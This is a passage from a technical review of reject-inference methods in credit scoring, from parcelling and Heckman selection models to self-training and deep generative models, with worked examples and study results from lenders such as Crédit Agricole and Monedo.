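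The result holds whether the outcomes are MAR or MNAR and whether or not the logistic model is correct, but it requires both models to use the same features. Zeng and Zhao recommend choosing the features again on the enlarged data, which can change the coefficients, but the added outcomes are still the first model's predictions. A decision tree can also change, because the extra cases may change where it splits the data.

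Some lenders draw each rejected applicant's outcome at random, so that a 40% risk becomes a default in 40% of draws. On average this gives the same result as fuzzy augmentation, but it adds noise that varies from run to run. Ehrhardt and colleagues describe Twins, another method that leaves the bank's model unchanged, which comes from the internal guidelines of the French bank Crédit Agricole. It feeds a repayment score and an acceptance score into a third logistic regression. Both scores are weighted sums of the same features, so the third model can only produce another weighted sum, and the best one is the repayment score the bank already had.

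Fuzzy augmentation does make the estimates look more precise. With 100 accepted applicants in the band, the standard error of the 15% default rate is 3.6 percentage points. Software that treats the 100 rejected applicants as real observations will report 2.5 points, although the lender has learned nothing new about repayment. Nguyen counts smaller standard errors as a benefit of reject inference, but adding rows with assumed outcomes would shrink them even when those rows add no information. The technique remains in use, and MathWorks' current tutorial *Use Reject Inference Techniques with Credit Scorecards* presents both the hard cutoff and fuzzy augmentation as remedies for the bias.

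### Parcelling and the analyst's guess

Parcelling starts from the same predictions and raises them. The analyst divides applicants into score bands and multiplies the predicted default risk of the rejected applicants in each band by a "prudence factor", ε, which is usually above 1. With q = εp, a rejected applicant adds

(ε − 1)px

to the equation at the first model's coefficients. If ε = 1, this is fuzzy augmentation and nothing moves. Any change in the model comes from the analyst's choice of ε.

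In the score band, 15% of accepted applicants defaulted. An analyst who assumes that rejected applicants default at twice that rate adds 30 defaults to the 15 on file, and one who assumes three times the rate adds 45.

| Method | Assumed defaults among the 100 rejected | Estimated default rate in the band |
|---|---|---|
| Label all as bad | 100 | 57.5% |
| Hard cutoff at 50% | 0 | 7.5% |
| Fuzzy augmentation | 15 | 15% |
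| Parcelling, twice the accepted rate | 30 | 22.5% |
| Parcelling, three times the accepted rate | 45 | 30% |
| *Truth* | *45* | *30%* |

Tripling gives the right answer only because the example was built that way. With the same records, a lender that accepts bands with a default rate under 25% would lend to this band if its analyst chose a multiplier of two and refuse it if the analyst chose three.

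The justification for a factor above 1 is that loan officers saw something relevant that is missing from X, which makes the outcomes MNAR. Kozodoi and colleagues accept that parcelling can work in that situation if the analyst gets the change in risk right. But Ehrhardt and colleagues note that the lender can neither estimate the factor from its data nor test it. They also question the premise that people without a loan are always worse risks, since some had been approved and took a better offer elsewhere. Using a single factor for all groups also assumes that the lender's refusals were equally well founded in each group. If officers turned down good applicants from one group more readily, the factor will exaggerate that group's risk.

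Analysts use various rules of thumb. Ehrhardt and colleagues used a factor of 1.15 in every band, which they describe as common in-house practice. Zeng and Zhao suggest checking whether the rejected applicants' overall default rate is high enough, "say, 2 times" the accepted rate, and raising it if not. In the Experian presentation, the accepted applicants' odds of repaying are three to six times those inferred for the rejected. The last two rules compare whole portfolios, in which rejected applicants also have worse scores, so the ratios are not directly comparable with a factor inside one band.

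Chen and Åstebro (2005), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach for Reject Inference*, try to calculate q instead of leaving the analyst to choose it. They extend the trend in default rates across the accepted score bands to the rejected ones, then average the result with the rates the old scorecard predicted. Each rejected applicant enters the likelihood with that q, so the calculation has the same form as parcelling. They defend the method by arguing that a scorecard with real predictive power makes the outcomes MNAR, but as with the German bank's scorecard, predictive power alone does not do this. Their q is also an extrapolation, and data on accepted loans cannot show whether the trend continues below the cutoff.

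### Labels bought from credit bureaus

A lender can get q by asking a credit bureau how rejected applicants behaved with other lenders. This is the only relabelling method here that adds new information about repayment. It assumes that an applicant who defaulted on another lender's product would also have defaulted on this one, even if the amount, interest rate and type of credit were different.

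Etimova and colleagues show how the labels come about. They searched bureau records for three months either side of the rejected application, and followed any account opened in that window for 12 months:

| What the bureau's records contained | Label | Share of rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A new account, less than three payments behind | Good | 10–15% |
| A new account, three or more payments behind | Bad | 1–2% |
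| A credit search by another lender, no new account | Bad | 33–44% |
| No search and no new account | None | 45–50% |

Nearly all the "bad" labels belong to people who got no loan, so nobody saw them default. Among rejected applicants who opened an account, between 6% and 17% went bad. Counting the unsuccessful searches as bad too raises the bad rate among labelled applicants to roughly 70–80%. Some of those people may have been refused elsewhere for poor reasons, and others may have decided against borrowing. Etimova and colleagues ask whether the rule is too harsh. If other lenders discriminate against a group, the rule counts their refusals of its members as defaults, which is label bias.

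Dropping the unsuccessful searches would leave only applicants whom another lender accepted, and that lender may have had good reasons, so their outcomes are selective labels too. Nguyen similarly argues that rejected applicants with no bureau record are unlikely to be a random subset. Chen and Åstebro also raise doubts about legality, data quality and cost, and Ehrhardt and colleagues say that such data are not available in France.

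### Reweighting accepted applicants

Reweighting assigns no outcomes to rejected applicants and uses them only to decide how much each accepted applicant should count. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Fit a model that predicts acceptance, using all applicants.
2. Sort applicants into bands by their score on that model.
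3. In a band with A accepted and R rejected applicants, give each accepted applicant the weight (R + A) / A.
4. Fit the repayment model to the accepted applicants with these weights.

The procedure assumes that accepted and rejected applicants in the same band would repay at the same rate. In the example band, each accepted applicant gets a weight of 2, so the 15 defaults count as 30 out of 200 and the estimate stays at 15%. Weights can make a model that covers many bands fit the riskier ones more closely, but they cannot correct the rate within a band.

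Credit-scoring papers often call this method augmentation and trace it to the 1970s. Crook and Banasik cite "Hsai 1979", and Nguyen cites Hsia's *Credit Scoring and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1978), a law journal article about the American statute against discrimination in lending. The article's abstract covers how scoring systems are built and operated, how they compare with human judgement, and the legal issues. It does not mention rejected applicants or weights, so the attribution to Hsia relies on the later papers. The name is ambiguous, since Open Risk Manual's *Reject Inference* uses "augmentation" for labelling rejected applicants with a hard cutoff.

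Banasik and Crook show that reweighting can depend on very few accepted applicants. They used data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone, and simulated a stricter rule that accepted 1,289 of 6,446 applicants. In the group least likely to be accepted, 37 accepted applicants represented 4,641 people, about 125 each. Of those 37, 31 repaid (84%), compared with about 61% of all the simulated rejects. Giving more weight to these unusual cases gave the model little information about bad risks.

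A very accurate acceptance model does not help either. If it predicted every past decision perfectly, each accepted applicant would have an acceptance probability of 1 and a weight of 1, so none would be weighted up to represent the rejected applicants.

### Modelling acceptance and repayment together

The Heckman approach tries to estimate how far the lender's unrecorded reasons for accepting people also predict repayment. It has one equation for each:

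a* = Zγ + u, and the lender accepts if a* ≥ 0

y* = Xβ + e, and the applicant repays if y* ≥ 0

Z contains the recorded features that affect acceptance, X contains those that affect repayment, and γ and β are their respective coefficients. The errors u and e stand for everything else. The model assumes they are jointly normal, each with variance 1, with correlation ρ. The lender sees whether y* is above zero only for applicants it accepted.

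If ρ = 0, the unrecorded reasons for acceptance have nothing to do with repayment, and the lender can fit the second equation to accepted applicants alone. If ρ is positive, accepted applicants are better risks than their recorded features suggest. Their average y* is

Xβ + ρ · λ, where λ = φ(Zγ) / Φ(Zγ)

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The ratio λ, known as the inverse Mills ratio, is large for people who were unlikely to be accepted. If ρ = 0.5, e averages 0.10 among accepted applicants who had a 90% chance of acceptance and 0.88 among those who had a 10% chance, because the second group needed a very favourable u to be accepted. Fitting the model without the correction would count that hidden advantage as an effect of their recorded features.

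Heckman's original method has two steps. The analyst fits the acceptance equation to all applicants and computes λ, then adds λ as a variable in a regression on the accepted applicants. The coefficient on λ estimates ρ. The second step suits a continuous outcome, but lenders observe only whether someone repaid. The bivariate probit model with sample selection, which Meng and Schmidt published in 1985, handles this binary outcome by fitting both equations at once. The estimates of β, γ and ρ are the values that make the observed records most probable, where each applicant was accepted and repaid, accepted and defaulted, or rejected.

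In the score band, where half were accepted and 85% of those repaid, ρ = 0 implies a default rate of 15% across the band. A ρ of 0.3 implies about 22%, and a ρ of about 0.52 implies the true 30%. All three fit the band's records equally well. To distinguish between them, the lender needs a variable that affects acceptance but not repayment directly, such as the leniency of a randomly assigned loan officer. Without such a variable, the estimate of ρ depends entirely on the assumed normal curve.

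Banasik and Crook also show that the selection model can fail to help even when outcomes are MNAR. Suppose the old scorecard used court judgments, staff followed it exactly, and the new repayment model lacks that feature. The outcomes are then MNAR given the new model's features. But the acceptance equation fits perfectly, so it has no error to correlate with the repayment equation's error, and the correction does nothing. The selection model can help when staff acted on information that predicts repayment and is missing from both equations. In Banasik and Crook's data, the estimated correlations were between 0.01 and 0.10 in absolute value, and none was statistically significant. When they combined the selection model with reweighting, the estimate was −0.99 for the strictest acceptance rule and between −0.09 and 0.19 for the other three.

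### Simulations and Crédit Agricole's loans

Ehrhardt and colleagues compared logistic regression trained only on accepted applicants with the hard cutoff, reweighting and parcelling. They first simulated applicants with eight features, using 20 training sets of 10,000 cases and a test set of 100,000. They hid the outcomes of everyone below a cutoff, which they progressively raised. They measured performance by the Gini coefficient, which is 1 if a model ranks every good applicant above every bad one and 0 if it ranks them at random.

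When the logistic model had the right form, the accepted-only model did as well as the hard cutoff and significantly better than reweighting and parcelling at high cutoffs. The hard cutoff can score well despite its biased coefficients because the Gini coefficient depends only on the order of the scores. Its predicted probabilities are still distorted, which matters if a lender uses them to set interest rates.

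When the logistic model had the wrong form, the accepted-only model was again the best of the four, and reweighting and parcelling did much worse. Reweighting should in theory help in this case, but it requires every applicant to have some chance of acceptance, and the simulated lender accepted nobody below the cutoff. The result is therefore a warning for lenders with strict cutoffs, but is less relevant to lenders whose staff make frequent exceptions.

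The real data came from three Crédit Agricole portfolios: about 200,000 loans through a consumer electronics partner, 30,000 through a sports company and 30,000 through the bank's website. Between 2% and 6% were bad. To create rejected applicants with known outcomes, Ehrhardt and colleagues raised the cutoff of each existing scorecard until about half of the applicants were still accepted. No method was significantly and consistently better than the accepted-only model, and the ranking of the methods changed with the portfolio and the rejection rate.

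These tests somewhat favour the accepted-only model. The researchers simulated rejections using a score and used the same variables in the new models, to stay as close as possible to MAR. Parcelling is meant for MNAR outcomes, so it had little to correct. The tests did not include applicants whom the bank had really refused.

Nguyen reached the opposite conclusion at another large French lender, reporting that ignoring rejected applicants hurt accuracy. Reweighting and parcelling were more accurate in that study than fuzzy augmentation and Heckman's correction. But the lender had rejected 142,571 of the 198,587 applications, and whether those applicants would have repaid was unknown, so no comparison on those data could check the predictions made for them. Ehrhardt and colleagues call performance figures based on inferred outcomes "deceptive" for this reason.

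They advise lenders to fit logistic regression to financed loans only, unless they have substantial outside information about rejected applicants or about how acceptance worked. The advice does not extend to every model. Decision trees, for example, depend on how common each kind of applicant is in the training data. Ehrhardt and colleagues say selection can bias these trees even when outcomes are MAR, so some reweighting may be necessary.

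## Semi-supervised methods: self-training, mixture models and generative networks

Semi-supervised learning developed largely for problems where labelling takes a lot of work but the labelled examples are not a biased selection, such as tagging photographs. A hard cutoff or parcelling assigns each rejected applicant an outcome once, whereas most semi-supervised methods revise those outcomes as the model changes. They still rely on an assumed link between features and repayment, and differ mainly in which link they assume.

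### Self-training and its weaknesses under selection

Self-training turns a model's own confident predictions into training data. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, describe the standard version:

1. Train a classifier on the accepted applicants.
2. Use it to predict every rejected applicant's risk of default.
3. Choose a confidence threshold, such as 95%. Label applicants with a risk above 95% bad and those with a risk below 5% good, and leave the rest unlabelled.
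4. Add the newly labelled applicants to the training data and retrain the classifier.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until everyone has a label or no prediction passes the threshold.

This amounts to applying a hard cutoff repeatedly, each time only to the most confident predictions. In the band of 200 applicants, where every predicted risk is 15%, it would label either none or all of the 100 rejected applicants, so no threshold would produce the true default rate of 30%.

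Self-training assumes that confident predictions are as reliable for unlabelled cases as for labelled ones. This may not hold when a scorecard determined which cases were labelled, and Kozodoi and colleagues (2024) describe four problems that result.

Overconfidence is worst far from the accepted applicants. In Feelders's illustration, the log-odds of repayment are 4X − 16 and the lender accepts everyone with X above 3. A logistic regression fitted to those loans gives an applicant at X = 1 about 6 chances in a million of repaying, and the lender has no outcomes below X = 3 to check this against. If the true log-odds levelled off below the cutoff, self-training would still label the applicants furthest below it first. More flexible models can also be overconfident, because they overfit the accepted cases.

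Mistakes carry over into later rounds. As with a hard cutoff, labelling an applicant with a 4% risk "good" further lowers the predicted risk of similar applicants, so more of them will pass the threshold in the next round, whether or not they would have repaid.

Self-training can also add the wrong mix of good and bad cases. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, using the same threshold for both outcomes preserves the class ratio of the accepted cases, although rejected applicants default more often. They studied Spanish micro-loans from the online lender Monedo, where 39% of the loans that passed the scorecard went bad, compared with 66% of a sample that the lender approved at random. Other selection rules can add a different ratio. For example, labelling the safest 2% good and the riskiest 2% bad adds one bad case for each good one, whatever the true ratio.

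The usual stopping rule makes these problems worse. It ends the process when no confident predictions remain, but retraining a model on its own labels tends to make it more confident, so the process can continue for too many rounds. Bücker cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that reject inference in a retraining cycle can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of one class, such as defaulters, that a model correctly identifies. A model can gain accuracy and lose recall by predicting the more common outcome for almost everyone.

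One response is to correct the model's confidence before using it. Liao, Wang and colleagues did this for business loans at the software company Intuit (*Combating Sampling Bias*, 2022). They used XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees, and adjusted its predictions with isotonic regression, which maps each raw score to a default rate without changing the order. Self-training with the adjusted predictions enlarged the training set by 15%, and the AUC rose from 0.737 to 0.740. The AUC is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most differences between pairs of methods were not statistically significant, though Intuit put the model into production in March 2021. Such an adjustment has to be fitted to known outcomes, so it may not hold for rejected applicants.

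### Bias-aware self-learning, step by step

Bias-aware self-learning, the method in the 2024 paper by Kozodoi and colleagues, modifies each part of self-training. Suppose a lender has 10,000 rejected applications. (The settings below are invented.)

To filter the rejected applicants, the lender first trains an isolation forest on the accepted ones. The forest splits the data at random until each case is isolated, which takes fewer splits for unusual cases. The lender then uses it to score how closely each rejected applicant resembles the accepted ones. It drops the least similar applicants, because predictions for them are unreliable, and the most similar, because they would add noise but little new information. Dropping 10% at each end leaves 8,000 of the 10,000 rejected applicants.

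**Labelling.** In each round, the lender draws a random sample of the remaining applicants, say 2,000, so that successive rounds cover different kinds of applicant. The lender predicts their risk with a logistic regression, using an L1 penalty to set the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero. The lender then labels the safest 1% good and the riskiest 3% bad, which adds 20 good cases and 60 bad ones. The lender chooses the ratio of bad to good labels, θ. A value above 1 assumes that the old scorecard was better than chance, so that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones. The risk cutoffs for the safest 1% and riskiest 3% in the first round also apply in later rounds. Otherwise the lender would label another 1% and 3% every round, however uncertain the predictions had become.

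**Training.** The lender trains XGBoost on the accepted applicants and the 80 new cases. This is the model that will score future applicants.

After each round, the lender tests the XGBoost model on a separate set of accepted and rejected applicants. It draws each rejected applicant's outcome at random, using the default risk from an earlier scorecard, and averages the results over repeated draws. The lender stops labelling when performance no longer improves and keeps the best model.

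The 2019 version already had the filter, the logistic labelling and the setting θ, but it stopped only when no rejected applicant passed the fixed thresholds. Testing on accepted loans alone would be a poor way to decide when to stop. Kozodoi and colleagues found in 2019 that the ranking of XGBoost models by AUC on accepted loans was almost unrelated to their ranking on a representative sample (correlation 0.01). The newer test includes rejected applicants but depends on the earlier scorecard's estimates of their risk. If that scorecard and the labelling model make the same mistake, the test will not detect it.

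The filter could also disadvantage groups with few accepted members. An isolation forest trained mostly on people from other groups may classify their rejected applicants as outliers, and the lender would then drop the cases for which it has the least data. Accuracy gains may therefore be unequal across groups.

### Why one model labels and another scores

Kozodoi and colleagues use logistic regression for labelling because it is less likely to overfit the accepted cases and can extrapolate beyond them. A tree-based model such as XGBoost groups applicants by their features and gives everyone in a group the same prediction, so beyond the range of the accepted applicants it can only repeat the prediction for the nearest group. Using a different kind of model for labelling also makes the final model less likely to reinforce its own errors.

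Rejected cases can change the final model without any new outcomes if a different type of model labels them. Fuzzy augmentation leaves a logistic regression unchanged because the labels come from the same regression. Bias-aware self-learning labels rejected cases with a logistic regression but uses XGBoost as the final model, so the new cases introduce the regression's straight-line extrapolation into XGBoost. This helps only if the straight line is roughly right just below the cutoff.

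Kozodoi and colleagues also argue that logistic regression is better calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks are closer to actual default rates. In Monedo's random sample, its predictions clustered around 40%, while XGBoost's were more often close to 0 or 1. But 66% of the people in that sample defaulted, so most of the logistic predictions seem to have been too low, as one would expect from a model trained on accepted loans. Bias-aware self-learning partly avoids this problem by labelling only the cases at the two ends of the ranking.

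### Why the method leaves most of the bias in place

Labelling every rejected applicant would make the training set's features match those of the applicant population. Kozodoi and colleagues chose not to label them all, because the outcomes of applicants far from the accepted ones are hard to estimate and wrong labels can do more harm than missing ones.

Bias-aware self-learning was tested on simulated applicants. Bias was measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the features in the training set with those in a representative sample and is 0 if the distributions match. It was about 0.60 for accepted applicants alone and fell to roughly 0 when every rejected applicant was labelled. However, the measure ignores outcomes, so it is close to 0 even when every rejected applicant is labelled bad. The most accurate versions of bias-aware self-learning labelled only about 3% to 9%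 of the rejected applicants. Labelling more reduced the measured bias further but made the models less accurate.

A 2026 successor, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, presents Confident Inlier Extrapolation (CI-EX), which also labels rejected applicants selectively, using outlier detection and a confidence rule over several rounds. Selective labelling still relies on outcomes being missing at random (MAR), at least near the cutoff.

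### Mixture models

Self-training has to label rejected applicants before using them, whereas a mixture model can use them without labels because it describes how features are distributed among people who would repay and among those who would default. Feelders (1996) applied this approach to credit scoring in *Learning from biased data using mixture models*.

Let π₁ be the share of applicants who would repay and f₁(x) the density of their features, meaning how common each combination of features is among them. Let π₀ and f₀(x) be the same for defaulters. The method chooses the shares and densities that maximise

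[sum over accepted applicants of log(π_y · f_y(x))] + [sum over rejected applicants of log(π₀ · f₀(x) + π₁ · f₁(x))]

An accepted applicant's outcome y is known, so only the density for that outcome appears. A rejected applicant could belong to either group, so both densities appear.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) finds a maximum by alternating two steps. The E-step uses the current estimates to calculate each rejected applicant's probability of default:

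q = π₀ · f₀(x) / (π₀ · f₀(x) + π₁ · f₁(x))

The M-step re-estimates the shares and densities from all applicants, counting each rejected applicant as a fraction q of a defaulter and 1 − q of a repayer. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge.

Fuzzy augmentation uses the same kind of fractional labels but leaves the coefficients unchanged. A logistic regression does not model the features, so a rejected applicant adds log(p + 1 − p) = 0 to the log-likelihood. *Modified logistic regression using the EM algorithm for reject inference* (2023) applies EM to a logistic regression under MAR. For a logistic regression on its own, the estimates should converge to the coefficients fitted to accepted applicants alone. In a mixture model, by contrast, a rejected applicant with a low X helps locate the defaulters' density.

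A density model needs the rejected applicants. In the illustration with a cutoff at 3, defaulters have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. Feelders (2003) calculated that the few defaulters the lender accepted have a mean of 3.53 and a variance of about 0.2, so a density fitted to them alone would be badly wrong. Including the rejected applicants removes the distortion if outcomes are missing at random, all applicants together are a random sample from the population, and the densities have the right form.

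The 1996 simulation satisfied all three conditions. It had 1,000 good and 1,000 bad applicants with two normally distributed features. The lender accepted 794, of whom 34 were bad, and 240 of the 1,206 rejected were good. Feelders started EM by assuming that every rejected applicant was bad. After 15 rounds, EM estimated that 50.7% of all applicants were bad, close to the true 50%. A second run, starting from the accepted applicants' bad rate of 4.3%, reached the same solution.

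The mixture model classified 95.2% of the rejected applicants correctly, almost as many as a model trained with all the outcomes (95.4%). The same type of model trained only on accepted applicants classified 69.8% correctly, which is worse than calling every rejected applicant bad (80%). Feelders acknowledged that the example was designed to show the method's possible benefits.

The mixture model had a smaller advantage in a later comparison with logistic regression, which is not distorted in the same way under MAR. With 150 applicants, 10% of them rejected, the error rate among the rejected was 23.3% for the mixture model and 28.7% for logistic regression. With 500 applicants, the rates were 20.1% and 22.1%. Feelders concluded in 2003 that lenders with enough data should prefer logistic regression, partly because the correct form of the densities is hard to know.

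Having many rejected applicants makes that difficulty worse. In one sample of Lending Club applications, 91% were rejected, so most terms in the objective measure only how well the model describes the features, without using known outcomes. If two bell curves are too simple for the data, the model may divide applicants by something other than whether they repay or default.

### Semi-supervised support vector machines

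A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that has as wide a margin as possible on both sides. The semi-supervised version (S3VM) also tries to keep rejected applicants out of the margin. Let f(x) = w · x + b be an applicant's score, with the boundary at zero, and let t be +1 for repayment and −1 for default. The method chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C · [sum over accepted applicants of max(0, 1 − t · f(x))] + C* · [sum over rejected applicants of max(0, 1 − |f(x)|)]

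The first term favours a wide margin. The second, weighted by C, penalises accepted applicants who are inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. The third, weighted by C*, penalises rejected applicants who are inside the margin, whichever side of the boundary they are on. The boundary therefore tends to move to where there are few rejected applicants. This relies on the low-density separation assumption, that few applicants lie near the true boundary between the classes, which is doubtful for loans.

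The third term implicitly gives each rejected applicant whichever label fits the current boundary better. With m rejected applicants, there are 2ᵐ possible sets of labels, and a search can easily settle on a poor one. Maldonado and Paredes (2010) tried self-training instead in *A Semi-supervised Approach for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring Using SVMs*. They assumed that rejected applicants were riskier, and they penalised uncertain cases near the boundary. Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2019) write in *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* that this method was faster and more accurate than an S3VM.

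Li, Tian and colleagues (2017) applied an S3VM to 56,626 accepted and 563,215 rejected applications from Lending Club, using a branch-and-bound solver, which rules out groups of solutions without trying each one. Mancisidor and colleagues report that the S3VM outperformed logistic regression and an ordinary SVM in that study, but they had much less success with it themselves. It needed 123 GB of memory for 34,100 applications because it stores a similarity for every pair of applicants.

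Its predictions were also of little use for lending decisions. On Lending Club data, every predicted default risk was below the cutoff, which was the actual default rate, so the model caught no defaulters. On credit card applications to Santander's Nordic consumer bank, every prediction was above the cutoff, so the model flagged every applicant. This may have happened because a boundary at the edge of the data also passes through a region with few applicants.

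*Reject inference in credit scoring based on cost-sensitive learning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) later combined an S3VM that weights some errors more heavily than others with joint distribution adaptation, which aims to bring the data distributions of accepted and rejected applicants closer together.

### Deep generative models

Mancisidor and colleagues keep the idea of a mixture model but no longer require the features themselves to form two bell curves. Their models summarise each application as a list of numbers, the hidden representation z. In the simpler version, Model 1, the outcome y determines which of two bell curves z comes from, and z determines the distribution of the features x. Neural networks set the centres and widths of these distributions. The cluster assumption now applies to z, so repayers and defaulters have to separate only after a transformation that the model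 learns.

EM is impractical here because it would require exact averages over all possible values of z. Instead, a network q(z | x, y) approximates the distribution of z for each application, and another network, q(y | x), predicts the outcome. Training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood. For an accepted applicant, the bound is

B(x, y) = average over z of [log p(x, y, z) − log q(z | x, y)]

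For a rejected applicant, the model adds up both possible outcomes, weighted by their predicted probabilities:

[sum over y = 0 and y = 1 of q(y | x) · (B(x, y) − log q(y | x))]

The full objective sums these bounds over all applicants and adds α · log q(y | x) for each accepted one. The extra term is needed because B(x, y) doesn't contain the classifier q(y | x), which would otherwise learn directly only from applicants whose outcomes are unknown. The weight α grows with the ratio of all applicants to accepted ones, so that a large number of rejected applicants does not outweigh the known outcomes.

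Mancisidor and colleagues contrast this with methods that extrapolate from accepted to rejected applicants. The model does measure how well the features fit each outcome, but its objective doesn't include the lender's decision, so two applicants with the same features get the same prediction whether or not they were accepted. The method therefore still relies on MAR, and on the two clusters matching repayment and default. If the clearest division in the data is between accepted and rejected applicants, the clusters may partly reflect that division instead.

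Model 2 adds a second hidden representation, which the classifier uses alongside the features. Both models were sometimes unstable in training and sensitive to their starting weights, so parts of their networks had to be trained in advance. Among more recent generative methods, the one by Moore and colleagues (2025) builds in causal structure, and FairAll, by Rateike and colleagues, is designed for repeated decisions.

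The main experiment compared methods on at most 34,100 applications from each lender, so that the S3VM could run:

| Method | AUC, Lending Club | AUC, Santander |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, accepted only | 0.627 | 0.709 |
| Neural network with self-training | 0.587 | 0.673 |
| SVM, accepted only | 0.628 | 0.739 |
| SVM with self-training | 0.621 | 0.727 |
| S3VM | 0.620 | 0.652 |
| Model 1 | 0.629 | 0.739 |
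| Model 2 | 0.636 | 0.743 |

Plain self-training made both kinds of model worse. Model 2 had the highest AUC for both lenders, but it beat an SVM that ignored rejected applicants by only 0.008 at Lending Club and 0.004 at Santander. Adding more rejected applicants made little difference. With 200 accepted Lending Club loans, increasing the rejected applications from 30,997 to 536,459 raised Model 2's AUC from 0.611 to 0.618, with a dip in between. Neither lender had outcomes for the people it rejected, so all these figures come from tests on accepted loans and do not show whether any of the methods predicts rejected applicants' repayment more accurately.

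## How much accuracy improves in simulations and where rejected cases were observed

To test a correction, researchers need to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and they rarely do. Kozodoi and colleagues list 28 earlier studies of reject inference. Only seven had a test sample that represented all applicants, and four of these used the same British data. Most of the other 21 tested their models on accepted loans.

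### Why accepted loans are a poor test

Crook and Banasik measured how misleading it can be to test a model only on accepted applicants. They used data from a lender that had accepted nearly everyone, and treated only the safest-looking fifth of applicants as accepted. A logistic regression trained on that fifth classified 89.3% of held-out accepted applicants correctly, but only 70.2% of all applicants. Classifying everyone as good would have been almost as accurate on the accepted applicants, because 89.1% of them were good. The AUC was also too high on accepted applicants, at 0.865 compared with 0.782 on all applicants. This AUC gap narrowed as the simulated acceptance rate rose, and was only 0.007 when four in five applicants were treated as accepted.

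Testing a model on accepted loans can also make it look worse than it is. At Monedo, the online lender with the Spanish micro-loans, Kozodoi and colleagues reported in 2019 an AUC of 0.730 on accepted loans and 0.801 on a random sample of applicants. This is probably because the random sample contains many obviously bad risks, who are easy to rank below the good ones. The old scorecard had already removed most of them from the accepted loans. On another measure, the model looked better on accepted loans, as is usual. Among the 30% of cases that the model rated safest, 84% were good in the accepted loans and 79% in the random sample.

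Testing only on accepted loans can mislead a lender comparing methods, because the error differs between methods and can change their ranking. At Monedo, labelling every rejected applicant as bad raised the AUC on accepted loans from 0.730 to 0.733, the second best of seven options. On the random sample, the same method had an AUC of 0.680, the worst of the seven. The small gains that Mancisidor and colleagues reported for their deep generative models could likewise disappear or reverse among all applicants.

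### A simulated lender

In a simulation, the researchers invent the applicants and therefore know every outcome. Kozodoi and colleagues wrote one that imitates how a lender's records build up, which they call the acceptance loop:

1. Generate a batch of applicants, some good and some bad. The lender has no repayment data yet, so it accepts those with the best value of one strong feature, which stands in for a credit bureau score.
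2. Reveal the outcomes of the accepted applicants and train an XGBoost scorecard on them.
3. Generate a new batch, accept the applicants whom the scorecard rates safest, and reject the rest.
4. Add the newly accepted applicants to the training data and return to step 2.

The simulation ran 500 rounds of the loop in each of 100 trials. Every round compared three models on a separate, representative sample: one trained only on accepted applicants, one that also used bias-aware self-learning, and an "oracle" trained on everyone's true outcomes. The main measure was the bad rate among the applicants a model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

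About 21% of the applicants accepted by the first model were bad. The oracle's rate was about 6 percentage points lower. Bias-aware self-learning closed about 25% of that gap, or 1.5 points, and 36% of the gap in AUC. The accepted-only model improved over the rounds as its data grew, but it never matched the oracle.

In a population where 30% of applicants were good, self-learning helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues expect the benefit to fade more slowly as acceptance rises in a population with more good applicants. The benefit also shrank as good and bad applicants became harder to tell apart, because self-learning then assigned more wrong labels. Gains were largest when 2% to 5% of accepted loans went bad. Below that range there were too few bad loans to learn from, and above it there were already enough that self-learning added little.

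The preceding results assumed that outcomes were MAR. To simulate outcomes that were not, Kozodoi and colleagues gave each applicant three features, hid one from the scorecard, and had simulated staff override some decisions using the hidden feature. Bias-aware self-learning still beat the accepted-only model at every override rate. The Heckman model, which is meant for MNAR outcomes, did very badly when overrides were rare but overtook self-learning once staff overrode more than 20% of decisions (25% according to the paper's discussion section). Kozodoi and colleagues consider that much intervention implausible at highly automated lenders but realistic at some banks. The Heckman model would be a considerable risk for a lender that doesn't know how often its staff departed from the scorecard, or why.

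Two choices in the simulation probably favour self-learning. First, the program labels each applicant good or bad and then draws features to match, whereas in real lending the features come before the outcome. Schölkopf and colleagues expect unlabelled cases to be informative when the outcome causes the features, as in the simulation. Second, the scorecard is an XGBoost model, which cannot extrapolate below the cutoff, so it can improve more with added cases than the logistic regressions for which Ehrhardt and colleagues found no benefit.

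### A lender that accepted almost everyone

The British data set covers 12,208 people who applied for a credit product in 1997. The lender occasionally accepted applicants it would normally reject, at some cost, so that it could build scorecards without reject inference. A few people dropped out at an earlier screening stage and left no record. About 35% of accounts were bad, meaning that the lender passed them to debt recovery within 12 months. The lender also recorded which applicants it would have rejected under its usual rules, about a third of the total.

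Under the lender's usual rules, there was almost no selection bias to correct. Crook and Banasik trained one logistic regression on the applicants whom the lender would have accepted and another on all applicants, and tested both on everyone. The AUC was 0.7818 for the first model and 0.7837 for the second, so even knowing exactly how the rejected applicants repaid raised it by only about 0.002. Reweighting lowered the AUC to 0.7765. Banasik and Crook think there was little bias because nearly 30% of the applicants whom the lender would normally accept were bad risks, which gave the model plenty of them to learn from.

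To imitate a stricter lender, they built an acceptance model on the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to sort the other 9,668, from England and Wales, into five equal bands. In the top band 89% were good, and in the bottom band 45%. They then supposed that the lender had accepted only the top band, the top two, and so on. Some variables went into the acceptance model but not the repayment model, as might happen when staff override a score. The table shows the AUC on a held-out sample of all applicants:

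| Share accepted | Accepted only | Reweighting | Selection model | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.782 | 0.736 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| 40% | 0.793 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.700 |
| 60% | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.801 | 0.783 |
| 80% | 0.804 | 0.803 | 0.804 | 0.803 |

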